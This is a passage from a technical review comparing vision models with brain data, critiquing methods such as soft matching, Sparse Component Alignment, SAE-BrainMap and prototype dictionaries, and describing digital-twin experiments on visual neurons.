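One-to-one matching lets researchers relabel the units but not mix them. They pair the units to maximize the average correlation between partners, as they do when comparing the atoms of two dictionaries. In the example, the rotation lowers this average from 1 to 0.71.

A model layer and a set of recordings rarely have the same number of units. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, therefore let each unit divide its weight among several partners. If the systems have N and M units, each unit in one gives out a total weight of 1/N and each unit in the other receives a total of 1/M. The soft matching score is the largest possible value of

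Σ Pᵢⱼrᵢⱼ

where rᵢⱼ is the correlation between unit i in one system and unit j in the other, and Pᵢⱼ is the weight that links them. When N equals M, this is the same as one-to-one matching.

Soft matching is more complicated than pairing each unit with the one it resembles most, but it keeps a large system from seeming similar to everything. Suppose system X has three units, Y has three unrelated units, and Z has copies of all six. Under the simpler rule, X and Y both match Z perfectly. Under soft matching, each unit in X has a weight of 1/3, but its copy in Z has a weight of only 1/6. The other half of the X unit's weight has to be matched to unrelated units, so the score is 0.5.

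Khosla and Williams used this score to test whether separately trained networks have similar axes. They took pairs of convolutional networks that classify small photographs and gradually rotated one network's activations away from its own axes. The score fell steadily as the rotation increased, in both early and late layers. This happened when the networks differed only in their starting weights, and also when they had different architectures or training datasets. The networks therefore shared more than their geometry, since their original axes matched better than random ones would, though they were far from identical.

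They then compared four ImageNet classifiers with responses in the ventral, dorsal and lateral visual streams of four people from the Natural Scenes Dataset (NSD). The lateral stream is a third route that handles motion and social information. Linear encoding scores barely differed between models or streams. Soft matching scores were higher for the ventral stream than for the other two, and convolutional networks matched the ventral stream better than transformers did.

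But low scores for voxels are hard to interpret. If a voxel averages two uncorrelated neurons with equal variance, its correlation with each is 0.71, the same as if the axes had been rotated by 45 degrees. A model whose units matched those neurons perfectly would therefore still score low on the voxel. To test the neurons' own axes with fMRI, researchers first have to separate the neural populations that share voxels.

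### Why some axes might be privileged

Khosla and colleagues found evidence for privileged axes in several brain systems and in convolutional networks trained on the same senses. The networks had no information about which categories matter to people, so biological importance can't be the only reason for such axes. The axes also improved generalisation when the researchers imposed biologically realistic constraints.

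If a network contained only weighted sums, its axes would be arbitrary, because the next layer could undo any rotation. Khosla and Williams suggest that activation functions such as ReLU remove this freedom. ReLU sets negative values to zero in each unit separately, so rotating the axes before this step changes which information gets through.

In *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network's axes affect how well it works. They trained 180 networks to sort photographs into ten categories. They also trained half the networks to match a reference network's axes as closely as possible at one layer, and the other half to avoid them. The matching networks classified more accurately at every layer tested, and the difference was larger in deeper layers.

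This supports the idea that some axes make a task easier, but soft matching, the measure used here, also depends on what the whole population represents. A network could avoid the reference axes by rotating the same information or by representing different, less useful information. A stricter test would keep the geometry fixed and change only the axes.

### Components in three visual streams

In *Sparse Components Distinguish Visual Pathways & Their Alignment to Neural Networks*, Marvi, Kanwisher and Khosla (2025) separated the voxels into components before comparing them with models. They extended the method previously used to find the food component and analysed the ventral, lateral and dorsal streams separately in four people from the NSD.

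Their method is a Bayesian version of non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF). It assumes that the components' responses to images and weights in voxels are more likely to be small than large, which favours sparse responses and weights. It then draws random samples of these values to find some that fit the data.

Because the results vary between runs, Marvi and colleagues ran the method 50 times for each person, with 20 components each time. They pooled the resulting 1,000 response profiles and discarded any that had no close neighbours in other runs. They sorted the rest into 20 clusters and took the median of each as a final component. Using 10 to 30 components gave similar results.

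They kept the components whose responses to the 1,000 shared images were most consistent across people. They then checked each component's name using people's ratings of how strongly each image showed the named property. The table gives the correlation between these ratings and the component's responses.

| Stream | Components and correlations with ratings |
|---|---|
| Ventral | Faces 0.80, bodies 0.70, scenes 0.63, food 0.60, text 0.44 |
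| Lateral | Implied motion 0.66, group interactions 0.45, hand actions 0.45, spaces within reach 0.31, scenes 0.30 |
| Dorsal | Implied motion 0.43, scenes 0.39 |

The ventral components repeat the earlier findings, and the lateral ones fit that stream's supposed role in social perception. The names fit the components less well outside the ventral stream. The dorsal names are also inconsistent, because the paper's discussion lists group interactions in place of implied motion. Still photographs may reveal little about areas that deal with movement and action.

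Marvi and colleagues decomposed the activations of AlexNet, ResNet-50 and vision transformers in the same way. The trained networks had components for faces, scenes, words and various animals, whatever their architecture or training objective. An untrained AlexNet had components for simpler visual properties.

### Sparse Component Alignment

To compare the networks with the brain, Marvi and colleagues devised Sparse Component Alignment (SCA). In each of the 50 runs, it assigns every image to the component that responds to it most. It then gives each pair of images a 1 if they share a component and a 0 if they don't, and averages these values over the runs. If images of a pizza and a salad share a component in 45 runs, their value is 0.9. The SCA score is the correlation between the brain's values and the model's over all pairs of images.

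The table gives the results for AlexNet. The measures have different scales, so the useful comparison is between streams within a row.

| Measure | Ventral | Lateral | Dorsal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear encoding, trained network | 0.180 | 0.179 | 0.232 |
| Linear encoding, untrained network | 0.091 | 0.096 | 0.120 |
| RSA, trained network | 0.347 | 0.222 | 0.199 |
| SCA, trained network | 0.187 | 0.047 | 0.058 |

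With linear encoding, AlexNet matches the dorsal stream best, although it learned to recognise objects, which is what the ventral stream specialises in. With RSA, the ventral stream scores moderately higher than the other streams. With SCA, it scores three to four times as high as the others, whose scores are close to those for an untrained network. The other trained networks gave similar results, and AlexNet's later layers matched the high-level ventral stream better than its earlier ones.

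Marvi and colleagues conclude that the networks share axes of tuning with neurons in the ventral stream, but their one-to-one test gives weaker support for this. When they paired the brain's components with the model's and averaged the correlations, they found only modest similarity in all three streams. SCA can give a higher score because it compares how the brain and the model group images. If the brain had one component for food and the model had separate ones for fruit and cooked dishes, their groupings would differ for some pairs of food photographs but match for almost all other pairs.

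SCA also assigns each image to a single component, so a photograph of someone eating has to count as either a face or food, even though the main advantage of a sparse code is that it can represent both at once. The ventral result is therefore good evidence that the networks and the cortex divide photographs into similar broad groups, but weaker evidence that their individual components correspond.

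To show that SCA detects changes of axes, Marvi and colleagues simulated data from sparse components and rotated it by between 2.25 and 9 degrees in each of a varying number of planes. The SCA score fell as the angle or the number of planes increased, while the RSA similarity between the original and rotated data stayed high.

This sensitivity depends on using NMF. A rotation, like multiplication by a random layer's weights, changes the atoms but not the sparse code. A rotation also preserves the atoms' lengths and the size of any reconstruction error, so a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can describe the rotated data just as well. NMF often can't, because the rotated atoms may need negative entries, which NMF doesn't allow.

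A brain and a model could therefore share every sparse atom without sharing the axes of their units. This would fit the view of Klindt and colleagues that meaningful directions lie between the axes of individual neurons. But if each unit in one system had an exact counterpart in the other, the two would also share their atoms, because a dictionary for one would work for the other after relabelling and rescaling the units.

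### When affine alignment implies shared axes

Yamins and Nayebi argue that the choice of measure matters less when the task is hard. Their main theorem concerns two networks, A and B, in which each layer applies an affine map (weighted sums plus constants) and then a function such as ReLU. The theorem assumes that one affine map converts A's values just before the ReLU in one layer exactly into B's, and that another does the same in the next layer. Every unit that A uses for the task in the earlier layer then has a counterpart in B, with the same input apart from its scale. A unit counts as used if its input crosses zero on the task's images and the next layer gives its output nonzero weight.

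The animal and outdoor units show why. Suppose the outdoor unit's input b stays at 1 while the animal unit's input a rises. After the ReLU, the animal unit's output is zero until a reaches 0 and then rises, so its graph bends at a = 0. The rotated units have inputs proportional to a + b and b − a, so their outputs bend at a = −1 and a = 1, and no weighted sum of those outputs bends at a = 0. The two networks matched perfectly before the ReLU, but no affine map can make them match after it. If two networks match both before and after the ReLU, their bends must be in the same places, so their axes must agree.

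The theorem also gives a minimum for the share of units that match:

share of A's units with a counterpart ≥ m/d

where d is the number of units in the layer and m is the smallest number of used units with which a network of that design could do the task equally well. If a layer has 768 units and the task needs at least 300, at least 39 per cent must match. An easy task might need so few units that the guarantee is almost empty.

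Real networks never match exactly, so Yamins and Nayebi prove an approximate version in which errors in the affine maps lower the minimum. How much they lower it depends on a constant that Yamins and Nayebi haven't calculated for any real architecture. The theorem therefore shows that the axes must agree once the errors are small enough, but not how small they have to be.

Another of their theorems assumes agreement only at the final layer. It requires each layer to be minimal, which roughly means that no unit duplicates the work of others. For all but a vanishingly small set of possible weights, agreement then extends to the earlier layers, one at a time. In the approximate version, the error can grow at every step. If each step could double the error, it could be 32 times as large after five steps, and the bound uses the square of this factor, about 1,000.

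Work by Thobani and colleagues on networks similar to AlexNet, trained from different random weights, fits this account. The networks' activations nearly matched up to an affine map just before each nonlinear step, matched less closely after it, and matched more closely again in the next layer's weighted sums. Yamins and Nayebi take the drop after each nonlinear step as evidence that the networks use these steps to perform the task.

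In transformers, the theorem applies to the attention heads and to the hidden units that have their own nonlinear step. It doesn't apply to the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its results, because no nonlinear step acts directly on its coordinates. Yamins and Nayebi think this explains why Kapoor and colleagues found no privileged axes in vision transformers. It could also explain why transformers did worse in Khosla and Williams's comparison with the brain, which used each model's second-to-last representation. Because the residual stream lacks preferred unit axes, researchers have a reason to look for atoms there instead.

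### Whether the theorem applies to brains

The theorem applies only when affine alignment is near-perfect at two successive stages. AlexNet's encoding scores of about 0.2 don't establish this, although even a perfect model would score below 1 because the scans are noisy. AlexNet also predicts the dorsal stream slightly better than the ventral stream, but its SCA score is much lower for the dorsal stream. At this level of accuracy, affine alignment is a poor guide to shared axes. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because its conditions aren't met.

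Cortical areas also differ from the layers in the main theorem, which assumes that each unit's output depends only on its own input. In Zhu and Rozell's account of V1, a cell's response depends on competition with its neighbours. Yamins and Nayebi expect their main ideas to extend to recurrent networks, in which units influence each other over time, but it is not yet known how well those ideas would describe the cortex.

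Nobody knows whether the brain is minimal in the required sense. Yamins and Nayebi speculate that it is, because unnecessary neurons would waste energy, but they leave measuring minimality in brains to future research. Higgins and colleagues' finding that many face neurons have similar preferences suggests considerable redundancy. Exact copies would not harm the match between axes, since they count as one in the theorem. Neurons with nearly identical tuning would be more of a problem, because small errors in an affine map could hide a mismatch between them.

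Finally, both systems have to solve the same task. The ventral stream supports object recognition, but nobody can write down everything it does as a single objective, and classifying ImageNet photographs is only a rough substitute. The theorem makes shared axes more plausible where a model and a brain area do similar, difficult work, but it doesn't justify inferring them from a good encoding score. Testing the theorem in the cortex would require single-neuron recordings at two successive stages and affine maps that predict nearly all of the neurons' repeatable responses.

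### Fewer than ten universal dimensions

If models and brains share very few dimensions, they may not have many matching atoms. In *Universal Dimensions of Visual Representation*, Chen and Bonner (2024) examined more than 200,000 dimensions from trained networks with different starting weights, architectures or tasks. To get these dimensions, they kept only each feature's maximum activation over the image, then computed the principal components of each layer separately.

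They gave every dimension two scores. Universality measures how well a weighted sum of another network's activations predicts the dimension, taking the median over the other networks. Brain similarity measures how well fMRI responses predict it, averaged over the eight people in the NSD. They computed both scores on the 872 photographs that all eight people had seen.

Most dimensions scored close to zero on both measures, so they were specific to one network and had no detectable counterpart in the brain. A small group, including dimensions from every depth of the networks, scored highly on both. Untrained networks also shared some dimensions, but fMRI responses predicted these much less well, so the images alone don't explain the agreement.

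Chen and Bonner then kept only the ten most universal dimensions of each network and repeated RSA against visual cortex. The trained networks' scores rose slightly, and rose again with only five dimensions. Chen and Bonner conclude that a small core of universal dimensions accounts for most of the similarity between networks and the brain.

This doesn't conflict with the evidence for privileged axes, because the analysis can't detect axes. Rotating a layer's activations leaves the values of its principal components unchanged, apart from arbitrary signs. Two systems that share a ten-dimensional space could therefore have the same axes within it or completely different ones. Chen and Bonner repeated their scoring using the single best-correlated unit or voxel instead of a weighted sum, and found the same overall pattern. But several dimensions could be matched to the same unit or voxel, so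 this was not a one-to-one match.

The number ten also depends on using RSA. A dimension with 100 times the variance of another contributes 100 times as much to the average squared distance, so RSA mostly reflects a few large dimensions. Many smaller ones could be shared without affecting the score. *Universal scale-free representations* (2024) aligned fMRI responses between people and found that most dimensions were shared, and that their variance declined steadily over four orders of magnitude. Some of the small dimensions that RSA misses are therefore real features of the human visual cortex, though this doesn't show that vision models have them too.

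Researchers disagree partly because they use the same words for different measurements. *GAC update* (Khosla, Benna and colleagues, 2026) is a joint statement on the neural code by researchers with opposing views, including Klindt and Kriegeskorte. They attribute the apparent contradictions partly to inconsistent operational definitions. For example, "shared dimensions" can mean a common subspace, matching axes within it, or matching sparse atoms.

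Chen and Bonner's result is more of a challenge to the claim that thousands of a model's atoms have counterparts in the cortex. They found that fMRI responses couldn't predict most network dimensions, even after adjusting for the reliability of the fMRI data. But they didn't test sparse dictionaries, and they suggest that other coordinate systems might reveal more universality.

Rare atoms are particularly easy to miss with these methods. If an atom has a coefficient of 1 in half the images and 0 in the rest, its coefficient has a variance of 0.25. If it has a coefficient of 1 in only one image in 1,000, the variance is about 0.001, which is 250 times smaller. The rare atom would have almost no effect on RSA and would probably be spread over many small principal components. It would be active in about one of 872 photographs, so even a direct comparison of its coefficient with a voxel's responses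 would need far more images.

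## Matching a model's sparse features to brain responses

The most direct test for shared features is to show a model and a person the same photographs, then compare individual features with individual voxels. Each feature of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has one value per photograph, and so does each voxel. If a feature and a voxel respond to the same things, their values will rise and fall together across the photographs. Researchers can compare every feature with every voxel and keep the best pairs.

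Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Bridge The Deep Learning Model and The Brain*, matched a model's sparse features to brain voxels using a method called SAE-BrainMap. They report similarities of up to 0.76, but that number is hard to interpret without knowing how they processed the signals and chose the feature-voxel pairs.

### How SAE-BrainMap works

Mao and colleagues compared six vision models with the brain responses of the eight people in the Natural Scenes Dataset (NSD). Two of the models, a transformer and a ResNet-50, came from CLIP. The other four were transformers: one trained on ImageNet's labels, DINOv2, MAE (which learned to fill in hidden parts of images) and SAM (which learned to outline objects). For every layer of every model, the researchers trained a ReLU autoencoder on ImageNet photographs, with 16 times as many atoms as the layer had dimensions.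 A 768-dimensional layer therefore had 12,288 atoms, and a transformer with 12 such layers had about 147,000.

The activation vector was the summary token, except in SAM, where it was the average of the patch tokens. Using one vector per photograph is convenient for fMRI but a poor match for early visual areas, where each voxel responds to one small part of the picture. A summary token may encode that a picture contains vertical edges without encoding where they are.

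The voxels came from nine areas: V1, V2, V3, human V4, and five areas that respond most to faces, bodies, scenes, words and food. Mao and colleagues averaged each voxel's responses over up to three showings of a photograph. They then calculated the cosine similarity between a feature's values z and a voxel's responses b across the photographs that only that person had seen, up to 9,000 of them:

similarity = Σ zᵢbᵢ / (‖z‖ ‖b‖)

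Within each layer, Mao and colleagues match every voxel to the most similar feature, and they call the resulting list a voxel dictionary. They also assign each voxel to the layer that contains its most similar feature overall. Many voxels can share a feature, and most features may have no voxel, so the matching isn't one-to-one.

### The reported similarities

The table gives averages over the eight people. The last column gives the same measure for a linear encoder fitted to predict the voxels' responses from a layer's activations.

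| Model | Best voxel | Average voxel | Average voxel, linear encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP transformer | 0.565 | 0.233 | 0.275 |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 0.588 | 0.231 | 0.190 |
| MAE | 0.513 | 0.225 | 0.223 |
| DINOv2 | 0.486 | 0.216 | 0.264 |
| ImageNet transformer | 0.473 | 0.207 | 0.259 |
| SAM | 0.430 | 0.198 | 0.242 |
| All models | 0.695 | 0.243 | 0.337 |

The 0.76 is the "all models" maximum for the first participant. The highest value for any single model in that person is 0.644, from CLIP's ResNet-50. A maximum over six models should equal the best of the six, but the combined figure is higher by 0.09 to 0.12 in every participant, and the paper doesn't explain why. The 0.644 is safer to rely on, but it is still the highest value among a very large number of feature-voxel pairs. The average voxel's best feature reaches only about 0.24.

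Mao and colleagues suggest that linear encoders predict the brain well because individual features already resemble voxels. The last column supports this only weakly. Before the ReLU, an SAE feature is a weighted sum of the layer's activations, so a linear encoder could reproduce the best feature and do at least as well on the same photographs. But for CLIP's ResNet-50, the encoder scored 0.190, below the 0.231 for single features. The encoder may have been badly fitted or scored on different photographs, and either would make the comparison between the two columns unreliable.

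### Centring and the missing ReLU

Without centring, the cosine between two signals can be misleadingly high, just as it can between two atoms. For two independent signals that both have mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected cosine is roughly

μ² / (μ² + σ²)

This is 0.5 when the mean equals the standard deviation, even though the signals are unrelated. The calculation isn't from the paper, and it doesn't explain the 0.76, because Mao and colleagues z-scored both signals (subtracted the mean and divided by the standard deviation), so their cosine is essentially an ordinary correlation.

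However, they took each feature's values before the ReLU, so they didn't compare the voxels with the sparse code. Suppose a feature detects surfing and is active in 10 photographs out of 1,000. The ReLU sets the other 990 values to zero, but before it they range from just below the threshold, perhaps for an empty beach, to far below it for a kitchen. A voxel that prefers outdoor scenes could correlate well with these values without distinguishing surfing from other outdoor activities. Because the feature's top images show surfers, someone might wrongly conclude that the voxel responds specifically to surfing.

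The method tests whether the directions an SAE finds predict single-voxel responses well. It can't show whether the model's units and the brain's share axes, because an SAE can describe a rotated layer equally well.

### Choosing and scoring on the same photographs

Mao and colleagues chose each pair and scored it on the same photographs. This inflates the scores, because the best of many features will fit some of the noise. For m unrelated features and n photographs, the highest correlation with a given voxel is approximately

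√(2 ln m / n)

With 10,000 features and 1,000 photographs, the highest correlation expected by chance between a voxel and any feature is 0.14, or about 0.12 with a more exact calculation. Finding a feature that correlates with each voxel at 0.12 is therefore not evidence that the features match brain responses.

SAE-BrainMap had more features (147,000) but also more photographs (9,000), and with those numbers the formula gives only 0.05 (again, this calculation isn't in the paper). Luck alone can't account for an average of 0.24, let alone 0.64, so the features and the voxels do respond to some of the same properties of the photographs.

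But unrelated features are an easy standard to beat, because photographs differ in obvious ways, such as whether they contain people or were taken outdoors, and many directions in a vision model will vary with those differences whether or not an SAE learned them. A better baseline would replace the atoms with random directions in the same layer. Suppose that a layer's variance is spread evenly over 50 dimensions, and the best weighted sum of its activations has a correlation of 0.4 with some voxel. A random direction would typically have a correlation of about 0.06 in magnitude, and the best of 12,288 random directions would reach about 0.2. If the variance were spread evenly over 768 dimensions instead, the best would reach only about 0.06.

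So a match of 0.2 could be strong evidence for the atoms or no evidence, depending on the layer. Mao and colleagues report no comparisons with random directions, shuffled photographs, principal components or untrained models, any of which would help distinguish these cases. They also used only one set of training settings, and acknowledge that the SAE's size, training method and data might affect the results. Since SAEs trained on DINOv2 with different seeds often learn different atoms, a voxel could also match a different atom after retraining.

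SAE-BrainMap doesn't report a noise ceiling either, which is the highest correlation a perfect model could reach with data this noisy, so its matches look worse than they are. *Prototypes of the Mind* (Chen, Ahn and Tsao, 2026) gives average ceilings between 0.50 and 0.60 for twelve category-selective areas in the same dataset. If SAE-BrainMap's voxels had a ceiling of 0.55, a correlation of 0.24 would account for about 19 per cent of the explainable variance, compared with 6 per cent of the total variance.

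Most of these problems have simple remedies. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) analyzed the NSD using only voxels above a reliability threshold that was the same for every model. For each person, it used the photographs that only that person saw for selection and fitting, and reported scores on the shared photographs, 907 of which had data from all eight people. SAE-BrainMap could have used the same split, with one set of photographs to choose each voxel's feature and the other to score it.

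Researchers have already made one of the missing comparisons for language. *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography* (2026) reports that SAE features from a language model predicted brain responses with a correlation of 0.285, a modest but real improvement over the 0.251 for principal components. Answers to about 100 questions about the text predicted the responses almost as well as 16,000 SAE features, with a correlation of 0.278.

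### Regions and layers

To check whether the pairs made sense, Mao and colleagues took the features in the CLIP transformer's last layer that were most similar to each category-selective area. They then looked at the five photographs from COCO's validation set and the Broden collection that activated each feature most. The photographs showed faces, bodies, scenes, words and food, in line with the areas' known preferences. This is encouraging, but the test isn't independent, because the NSD's photographs also came from COCO and some of the same pictures may have been used both to choose the features and to check them. The comparison also covers only whole areas, and five top images can't show how well a label such as "faces" describes a feature. In MAE and SAM, the features chosen for the body, scene and word areas mostly responded to simpler visual properties.

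Mao and colleagues also compared the voxel dictionary with the weights of the linear encoder, which they treat as ground truth for each voxel's function. They calculated which voxels had similar features and which had similar encoder weights, then correlated the two patterns. The average correlation ranged from 0.501 for MAE to 0.188 for the CLIP transformer, even though the CLIP transformer's features had the highest average similarity to voxels of any single model. Both patterns come from the same brain responses and the same layer, so some agreement was to be expected.

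Early visual areas tended to match early layers, and category-selective areas matched later ones. In the CLIP and ImageNet transformers, the later areas best matched layers 10 and 11 rather than the final layer. SAM's final layer matched early visual cortex and the scene area. Mao and colleagues attribute this to the importance of simple visual features for outlining objects.

They summarised the order of the layers with a score that averaged 0.87 to 0.94, depending on the model. They gave voxels in V1 to V4 a value of 0 and voxels in the other areas a value of 1, and took the cosine between these values and the layer numbers. The formula, as written, doesn't subtract the mean from either list. If half the voxels were in the later areas and every voxel had a random layer from 1 to 12, the score would already be about 0.62. With 70 per cent of voxels in the later areas, it would be 0.74. The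 reported scores are higher, and other methods find the same general order, so the hierarchy is probably real, but it is much less precise than a score of 0.9 implies.

Finally, Mao and colleagues used the voxel dictionary to map each layer's activity onto the cortex. They infer that the CLIP transformer first processes simple information, turns it into information about scenes and bodies, and later reconstructs some of the simple information. This interpretation assumes that each voxel's feature describes what that voxel does reasonably well, which an average correlation of 0.24 doesn't establish.

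### Prototypes instead of SAE features

Chen and colleagues tried a different kind of sparse feature, which they call a prototype. They reduced DINOv3's 16 × 16 grid of patch tokens to 8 × 8, then used a small transformer to combine information from the patches. They represented each resulting vector as a weighted sum of the 128 most similar prototypes from a dictionary of 1,000, with positive weights that summed to 1. A decoder used this sum to predict the features of the next patch, so training favored prototypes that capture how parts of a scene go together, not just ones that rebuild the current patch.

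To predict fMRI responses, they averaged the prototypes' weights over the 64 positions, learning how much each position counted, and fitted a linear map from these averages to the voxels. They held out a tenth of each person's data for testing. With DINOv3's transformer, the average correlation across eight areas was 0.394, about 70 per cent of the noise ceiling, compared with 0.338 for a linear map from the original features. The prototypes also beat the original features from two other vision models in all eight areas, but did worse than them in the retrosplenial cortex, one of the four other areas tested.

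The improvement may not be due to sparsity, because the prototypes had other advantages. The small transformer mixed information across the image before the dictionary was applied, a step the original features lacked. The prototypes were also learned from COCO, the source of the NSD's photographs. When Chen and colleagues relaxed the sparsity limit or added more prototypes, the correlation changed by only about 0.01.

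The prototypes are directions in the space of the added transformer, so they aren't atoms of DINOv3 in the usual sense. A match between a prototype and a voxel would not show that DINOv3 itself represents anything along that direction.

Chen and colleagues also state that prototypes predicted fMRI better than an SAE trained on DINOv3 and described brain areas more coherently. For the occipital face area, the top prototypes showed close-up faces, while the top SAE features showed a mixture of faces and text. For the extrastriate body area, the top prototypes showed sports scenes, while the top SAE features showed close-up faces and barely moving animals. But their tables of prediction results contain no score for the SAE, they don't give its size or sparsity, and they judged coherence by looking at the pictures. The comparison is a reason to try other sparse methods on brain data, but it isn't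 yet good evidence that SAEs are worse.

Chen and colleagues also tested how many prototypes are needed to predict a voxel's response. For one participant, they ranked the prototypes by weight and refitted the model with only the top few. The average correlation was 0.214 with four prototypes, 0.272 with 16 and 0.329 with 64, compared with 0.416 with all 1,000. Four prototypes therefore explained roughly a quarter of the variance that the full model explained, and 64 explained less than two thirds. A different set of four might do better than the four with the largest weights. Still, a typical voxel seems to reflect many prototypes, as one would expect from pooled activity, and pairing it with a single feature leaves most of its predictable response unexplained.

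Naming can go wrong, as in the word areas. Several of the top prototypes for the visual word form area showed food. Chen and colleagues suggest that food and letters share dense, repeated patterns. Alternatively, neurons for food and neurons for words may share voxels there, since Khosla and colleagues found that food-selective neurons are often mixed with other populations. The weights are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

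For many areas, especially those for faces and bodies, independent fits to different people selected some of the same prototypes. The fits for all eight people used the same dictionary, so this shows that the areas have similar preferences in different brains, but not that another training run would produce the same prototypes. *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models* (2026) reports similar consistency for language, with fits to individual brains repeatedly selecting the same small set of SAE features. That study also tested whether the features chosen for one voxel could predict the responses of other voxels. A feature that fit only one voxel's noise would fail this test. Chen and colleagues caution that their prototypes need not correspond to anything the brain implements.

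### Similar judgements from different dimensions

Noise in brain recordings could always explain a poor match between features. People's judgements of similarity avoid this problem and can be collected in much larger numbers. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2024) uses these judgements to compare sparse dimensions in people and a network directly.

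The human data were 4.7 million judgements in which people saw three objects and picked the odd one out. The network, VGG-16, was given the same task using the activations of its second-to-last layer. The two images whose activation vectors had the largest dot product counted as the similar pair, and the third as the odd one out. This gave 20 million simulated choices about the same 1,854 kinds of object.

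They then used the same method to explain both sets of choices. It describes each object with a few non-negative values, one for each dimension that applies to it, and adjusts the values until objects that people or the network tend to group together have similar ones. The method used 68 dimensions for people's choices and 70 for the network's. Both sets of dimensions captured more than 80 per cent of the variance in similarity between images.

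The overall similarity patterns of the people and the network correlated moderately, at 0.55. When Mahner and colleagues paired each human dimension with the network dimension that correlated with it most, the best pairs reached 0.80 and the rest declined gradually. It took 40 of the network's dimensions to account for 95 per cent of the overall agreement, so a handful of good pairs didn't explain it.

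Even the well-matched pairs differed in meaning. One pair appeared to represent animals, but the human dimension was high for animals in general, including some for which the network's dimension was very low. The network's dimension was also high for cages, mesh and various natural objects. Another pair looked like "stringy things", but the network's version included thin, curvy objects that weren't stringy. Raters who didn't know which dimensions came from people judged the human dimensions to be mostly semantic, and the network's to be more often visual or a mixture of the two. Four other networks showed the same bias.

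A person and a network can pick the same odd one out using different dimensions. Given a dog, a cat and a car, a person might reject the car because it isn't an animal, and a network might reject it because it isn't furry. Given a fish, a cat and a fur coat, the person would reject the coat and the network would reject the fish. Mahner and colleagues found many cases in which people and the network agreed but relied on different dimensions.

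The network's dimensions had looked convincing in isolation because their top images made sense, heatmaps picked out sensible parts of the photographs, and images generated to maximise a dimension fitted its label. The differences became clear only when the researchers looked for images that scored high on one member of a pair and low on the other. Researchers could compare a feature with a voxel in the same way, by finding photographs that strongly activate one but not the other. Mao and colleagues looked only at images that activated their features.

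Mahner and colleagues were also more careful about selection when they checked whether the dimensions recurred across 32 training runs. They used half the objects to find each dimension's best match in the other runs, and the other half to measure how good that match was.

The results depend partly on the rule used to determine the network's choices. A dot product gives the most influence to the units with the largest activations, and another rule might produce more human-like dimensions. People's judgements about objects can also draw on knowledge that visual cortex doesn't represent, so a mismatch with those judgements doesn't imply an equal mismatch with the ventral stream.

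### Single neurons

Single-neuron recordings avoid the ambiguity of voxels, which pool the activity of many neurons. *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026) describes a way to match neurons in visual cortex to a model's ordinary units instead of SAE features. For each neuron, a regression with an ℓ1 penalty selects a fixed number of units on training images, and a ridge regression then refits the response using only those units.

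Trained models were generally easier to distinguish from models with random weights when the regression could use very few units. This may be because a large enough set of random features can approximate almost anything, while a small set predicts well only if it contains something close to what the neuron responds to. Limiting the number of features would also be a good test of SAEs. If three SAE features from a trained model predicted neurons as well as thirty of the model's ordinary units, that would be evidence that the SAE features are closer to the neurons' tuning.

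In *Can neurons speak?*, Marin-Llobet, Hakim and colleagues (2026) indirectly applied an SAE to spikes from mouse visual cortex. They trained a network to convert the activity of a group of neurons into the patch tokens that CLIP would produce for the film frame the mouse was watching. A language model could then describe the frame from the neurons' activity alone. For 18 photographs the network had never seen, the descriptions resembled the correct captions slightly more than mismatched ones (similarity scores of 0.282 versus 0.222).

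Marin-Llobet and colleagues compared three types of inhibitory neuron by passing the predicted tokens through an SAE with 49,152 features. The three types shared most of their strongest features. The features distinctive to PV neurons suggested small rounded objects, those distinctive to SST neurons suggested cars, and those distinctive to VIP neurons suggested lighting. The feature lists changed little when the team resampled the moments of the film 200 times.

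These features belong to CLIP, and the network had learned to produce CLIP's tokens, so the analysis would have returned CLIP features whatever the neurons encoded. The resampling also kept the same few neurons (73 PV, 49 SST and 33 VIP, pooled across mice). Descriptions were better than a random caption only with about 30 neurons in V1 and 50 to 100 in higher visual areas. The VIP group's emphasis on lighting could therefore partly reflect a poor readout that defaults to vague descriptions. Marin-Llobet and colleagues call that finding tentative and say they haven't tested whether the contrasts hold within individual animals.

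A direct test would correlate SAE features with each neuron's firing, as SAE-BrainMap did with voxels. But these recordings include only 118 photographs, so the best-matching of 49,152 unrelated features would reach a correlation of nearly 0.4 with a neuron by chance. Matching features to single neurons will need either thousands of photographs per neuron or a much shorter list of candidate features, chosen before anyone looks at the responses.

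## Testing cortical neurons with images chosen to drive them

Fur and eyes tend to appear in the same photographs, so a neuron that responds only to fur will also correlate with a model's feature for eyes. Researchers get stronger evidence of a match by choosing or making images that should change the neuron's response, then checking whether they do.

### Building a digital twin

A digital twin is a model that predicts how a particular neuron would respond to any image. Researchers build and test one in four steps:

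1. They show the animal thousands of photographs and record the neuron's responses.
2. They fit the model. A trained vision network usually supplies the features, and the fitting finds the neuron's receptive field and a weight for each feature there.
3. They use the model to find images that should drive the neuron most or least. They can either search a large collection or start from random noise and repeatedly adjust every pixel in the direction that raises (or lowers) the predicted response.
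4. They show these images to the animal, mixed with control images, and compare the neuron's responses with the predictions.

Higher contrast alone makes many neurons fire more, so the synthesis in step 3 has to limit the image's total contrast.

In 2019, Walker and colleagues showed synthesised images to neurons in mouse V1, and Bashivan and colleagues did the same in macaque V4. The images drove strong responses in both areas. However, each of Bashivan and colleagues' recording sites probably picked up several neurons, so the complex patterns they found might not have been the preferences of single cells.

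Digital twins can also reveal kinds of tuning that nobody was looking for. AZoLifeSciences' *Newly Discovered Neurons Respond to Complex Spatial Frequencies* (2026) describes work by Ding and colleagues on mouse V1 neurons with two-part receptive fields. These neurons respond to differences in texture or fineness of detail, which could help separate an object from its background. According to Neuroscience News' *AI Models Predict New Vision Mechanisms in Real Brains*, a team in Göttingen made the predictions and experiments on mice at Stanford confirmed them. The V1 dictionaries learned from natural images consist mostly of single striped patterns, none of which obviously corresponds to such a neuron.

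### Preferred images in macaque V4

Researchers later recorded from more than 1,200 single neurons in V4 in two monkeys. In each session, a monkey saw roughly 9,000 to 12,000 greyscale photographs for 120 milliseconds each. They built the twins on a ResNet-50 trained to classify images correctly even after small changes designed to mislead it. The twins' predictions had an average correlation of 0.43 with the neurons' mean responses to new photographs.

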